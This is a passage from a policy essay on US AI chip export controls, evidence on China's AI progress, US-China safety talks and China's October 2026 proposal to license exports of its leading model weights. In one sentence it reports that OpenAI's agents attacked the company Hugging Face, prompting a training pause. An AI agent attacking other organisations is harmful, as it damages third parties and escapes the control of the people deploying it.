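2. A country with a big lead can take its time and survive a few mistakes. One that is level with its rival has to improvise.
3. Export controls keep China further behind.
4. Export controls therefore help the United States regulate AI well.

He compared a government without a lead to a student who does all his homework the night before. He called the need for time "one of the key underlying points of all the controls." BIS did not include this need in its published reasons for its first chip rule in 2022, though officials may have had it in mind.

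The argument depends on somebody using the extra time for safety. For the sake of discussion, McGuire supposed that Chinese developers were about a year behind. The voluntary tests in President Trump's June 2026 order take up to 30 days. If the developer did nothing else during a 30-day test, it would use up about a twelfth of the lead. Four tests a year would use up a third, but in practice a company could train its next model while officials tested the last one. Even a six-month lead would leave room for a compulsory test of this length, so a shortage of time does not explain why the United States doesn't require one.

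The government did not use the earlier years well either. Biden's short-lived reporting scheme delayed no release. The 18 days that Fable 5 spent offline are the clearest case of the government slowing an American developer for safety reasons, and McGuire himself considered the episode chaotic. He could fairly answer that even a wasted lead is better than none, since a later government might use it. But that would make the controls at most a precondition for safety work.

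Companies have sometimes slowed down on their own. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026 after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. A few weeks earlier, the Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K3, which surprised Silicon Valley by how close it came to American models, so a comfortable lead over China doesn't seem to have been the reason for the pause.

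American developers also race one another. McGuire counted only three companies that mattered at the frontier, all presumably American, since he treated Chinese developers as behind. Refusing chips to China gives none of the three a lead over the other two. A company that fears losing customers to another therefore has as much reason to hurry as before, unless the government makes all three wait or they agree to wait together.

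The argument also depends on the assumption that Americans would be the more careful leaders. According to an article on Lawfare, a site about law and security, Chinese developers registering a generative AI model must document where the training data came from, pass tests covering 31 listed safety risks, and file a plan for when the model produces forbidden output. Much of this is censorship, and passing is little indication of whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Still, it is a compulsory check before release, which American developers don't face.

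### Did the controls keep China behind?

The best evidence that controls enlarge the American lead concerns computing power. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), citing Epoch AI, reports that the most heavily trained Chinese models had used roughly 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations by October 2026. That is a fifth of the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold that Biden's officials chose three years earlier. An expert interviewed by the Harvard Kennedy School also thinks American policy has slowed the leading Chinese laboratories, but adds that it may harm US interests.

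*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power but doubts that this will hold back their AI for long. Smugglers get chips through third countries, and developers can get more from each chip with better algorithms and model designs. The paper's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built highly competitive models far more cheaply than American rivals. Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading.

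DeepSeek's success shows that the controls did not stop Chinese developers, but they may still have slowed them. Nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with five times as many chips. American companies can also copy an efficient method once it is public and run it on more hardware. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, which summarizes a Financial Times report from July 2026, says Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's "flagship" Opus 4.8 on most benchmarks, but Anthropic had released the stronger Fable 5 the month before.

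I think the controls have given the United States an advantage in computing power and a smaller, less certain one in model quality. Because of smuggling and the sales that Trump allowed, we can't infer much from this record about what strict controls would have achieved.

Controls could also shrink the lead in the long run by pushing China to make its own chips. The strongest reply is that China had decided to do this eight years before the October 2022 rule, so the rule can't have caused that decision. Gregory Allen, in CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, notes that China announced more than $100 billion in subsidies for its chip industry in 2014. Its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, aimed to replace imported chips with Chinese ones in key industries.

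Although China wanted to replace American chips, it was still buying them. Allen cites a study of 21,088 Chinese military contracts from 2020 in which every purchase of AI chips specified an American product. If even the military preferred Nvidia, private companies had little reason to buy a weaker Chinese chip until American rules restricted sales of the better one. Allen also says that China "doubled down" after earlier American sanctions on the telecommunications companies ZTE and Huawei, so American restrictions had sped up the effort to replace American chips before.

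The same controls made it harder for Chinese chip companies to serve their new customers. The 2022 rule also covered chipmaking machines, and the Netherlands and Japan announced similar limits in March 2023. Together with the United States, they account for nearly 90% of world sales of those machines, by Allen's figure. Allen, who supports the policy, expected the shortage of machines to matter more than the added demand for Chinese chips, and wrote that China "could spend a trillion dollars and still fail."

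### Talks while the controls were in force

The United States and China held an official dialogue on AI in May 2024, 19 months after the first chip rule and seven months after BIS tightened it. They held no other for more than two years. In May 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to start a new intergovernmental dialogue. On September 25, after another summit, the US government announced that dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reported further progress on both in October.

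The two governments can agree to talk about AI safety while chip controls are in force. But the 2026 agreements came after Washington had eased its chip controls and reportedly stopped adding companies to the Entity List. They show that China will tolerate existing restrictions, but they are weaker evidence of how it would react to new ones.

Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) that the main obstacles to cooperation are political. She writes that it would help to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. She says the United States wants to discuss shared dangers while increasingly treating Chinese AI as a threat. She also criticizes Beijing for not saying publicly what it wants from the talks.

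Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer chances to meet, and that scientists should be able to join safety discussions without fearing trouble over later travel. These harms are more ordinary than a canceled summit and would be hard to see from outside. She doesn't claim that China ever refused a safety meeting because of chips.

China's official protests have mostly been about trade. When the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, China's commerce ministry accused it of misusing export controls and breaking international trade rules, according to People's Daily's *China firmly opposes U.S. restrictions on AI exports* (2025). The ministry promised "necessary measures" to protect China's interests but did not threaten to withhold cooperation on AI safety.

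Chinese work on AI safety also grew while the controls were in force. In a June 2025 study of CnAISDA, a Chinese counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found experts who seemed genuinely concerned about catastrophic risks and wanted common international standards. It expected three obstacles to working with the United States: uncertainty about the future of CAISI, the Trump administration's preference for talking about AI's opportunities, and hawkish attitudes in both countries, the only one that might include the chip controls.

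Some supporters hope the controls will help bring China to an agreement, because a country that is losing a race has more reason to accept a joint slowdown. They advise keeping this advantage until there is a treaty. This could work, but Washington would have to offer to relax the controls as part of a deal, and neither Biden nor Trump made such an offer when imposing them. China would also have to trust the United States to honor the deal, and repeated restrictions make that harder.

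BIS soon tested Xiao's advice by releasing its rule on remote access in November 2026, the month by which the two governments had planned to hold their next exchange. If the talks go ahead and cover real incidents, her fears about timing will look exaggerated.

### China's proposal to license its own models

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. Twenty-three of them concern AI. The ministries would ban six of these and require licenses for the other 17, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The license requirement would cover the weights of China's strongest models, along with source code and training methods. It resembles the control on model weights in the AI Diffusion Rule:

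| | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | China's proposal, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Models that reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, 2 trillion parameters or a "global leading" level |
| Open models | Published weights exempt | Technology already public exempt; automatic licenses for new open releases |
| Use over the internet | Not covered | Not covered |
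| Easier terms | Companies from the United States and 18 allies | Chinese companies' own data centers abroad, and members of a cooperation body that China launched |
| Status in mid-November 2026 | Never enforced, about to be formally rescinded | Draft, but exporters must already register |

The number 10<sup>26</sup> looks directly borrowed. The commerce ministry said it had consulted common international practice, in a statement reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). But no Chinese model had reached that number by October, so a rule that only copied it would have covered nothing. The ministries added a test of size, based on a model's parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Four recent Chinese models, including Kimi K3, have more than 2 trillion. ChinaTalk explains that this test suits Chinese companies' models better because developers who are short of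 chips often build very large models that use only a small part of themselves for each task. The amount of training therefore understates how good these models are.

China could also have taken the number from Biden's order on safety reporting or from California's AI law, SB 53, neither of which controls exports.

China copied American export law more plainly in the controls it announced in October 2025 on foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) identifies Chinese versions of three American rules: the foreign direct product rule, the de minimis rule, which covers foreign goods with more than a small share of controlled content, and a rule covering affiliates of listed companies. China had also learned to use export controls in bargaining. A month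 after announcing these measures, it suspended them until November 10, 2026, following trade talks with the United States, according to Chambers (2026).

Some of the causes are Chinese. China has kept a list of export-controlled technologies since 2001. In August 2020, while the first Trump administration was forcing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added speech recognition, text recognition and personalized recommendations to the list (Taipei Times, *China to curb some AI tech exports*, 2020). This was two years before the American chip rules. More recently, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese AI startup that had moved to Singapore, but Chinese regulators had the deal reversed. Under the new proposal, China could stop such a sale by refusing an export license.

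The rest of the list also suggests that China is guarding its own best technology. It includes 12 solar technologies and five in biomedicine, which have nothing to do with American controls on AI chips. Ryan Etzcorn, a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), noted that China has a growing edge in all three industries. The HK01 commentary *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026) gives the same explanation, but adds that the list gives China a counter to American chip controls.

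The June order against Anthropic may have encouraged the ministries too. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026) dates the first closed-door talks about restricting Chinese models to June. But it doesn't specify whether they began before or after June 12, and Manus had already given officials a reason to act.

China seems to have borrowed American methods for a purpose it already had. It would probably have protected its leading AI models without the chip controls, as it protected its solar and rare-earth technology. The American example made this protection easier to defend as normal and gave Chinese officials existing rules to adapt.

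The ministry gave safety as one of its reasons. Its spokesperson warned that criminals or other non-state groups could get AI that writes malicious code, and said China wanted to keep AI under human control. This is closer to the language of AI safety than anything in BIS's first chip rule. The spokesperson also said the changes targeted no country and offered to talk with other governments about the spread of dangerous AI and loss of control.

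The draft is a much less convincing safety measure. A Chinese developer could keep a dangerous model in China without a license, and foreigners could use it over the internet. The "global leading" test covers models in the world's top ten on any of several measures, including safety. A company could therefore need permission to send a model's weights to a foreign partner because the model was unusually safe, although an open release would get automatic approval.

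### How much of this was due to BIS

Nearly all of this evidence is about the controls themselves, and would look much the same if another American agency had run them. China has objected in similar terms to measures that did not come from BIS. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the idea of sanctions over claims that Chinese companies had copied American models. When US officials threatened such sanctions, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of politicizing technology and trade. Another example is the 2020 dispute over TikTok, which was about a forced sale.

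BIS's place in government could plausibly make Chinese developers wary of cooperating on safety, because CAISI, the natural American partner for CnAISDA, is also part of the Commerce Department. A Chinese company that shared a worrying test result with CAISI would be giving it to the department that decides whether its suppliers can sell it chips. Silicon Ranch's division of labor between controllers and engagers works for RAND and METR, but not inside the Commerce Department, which contains both. Carnegie's account of the obstacles to cooperation doesn't mention this concern.

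China's draft is also a useful comparison because a commerce ministry with a different history and a different law wrote it. The ministry discussed losing control of AI, which BIS's chip rules left out, so an export authority can evidently consider that danger. Yet the draft's rules still depended on whether technology crossed a border, and they gave favored partners easier terms. That fits the instrument mechanism better than the mission mechanism.

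Qian's complaint is a modest point in BIS's favor. She objects to calling chip controls AI safety, and BIS has mostly called them national security. Officials at a safety agency running the same controls would have had every reason to call them AI safety, and Chinese scientists would have had more trouble telling a safety proposal from an attempt to hold their country back.
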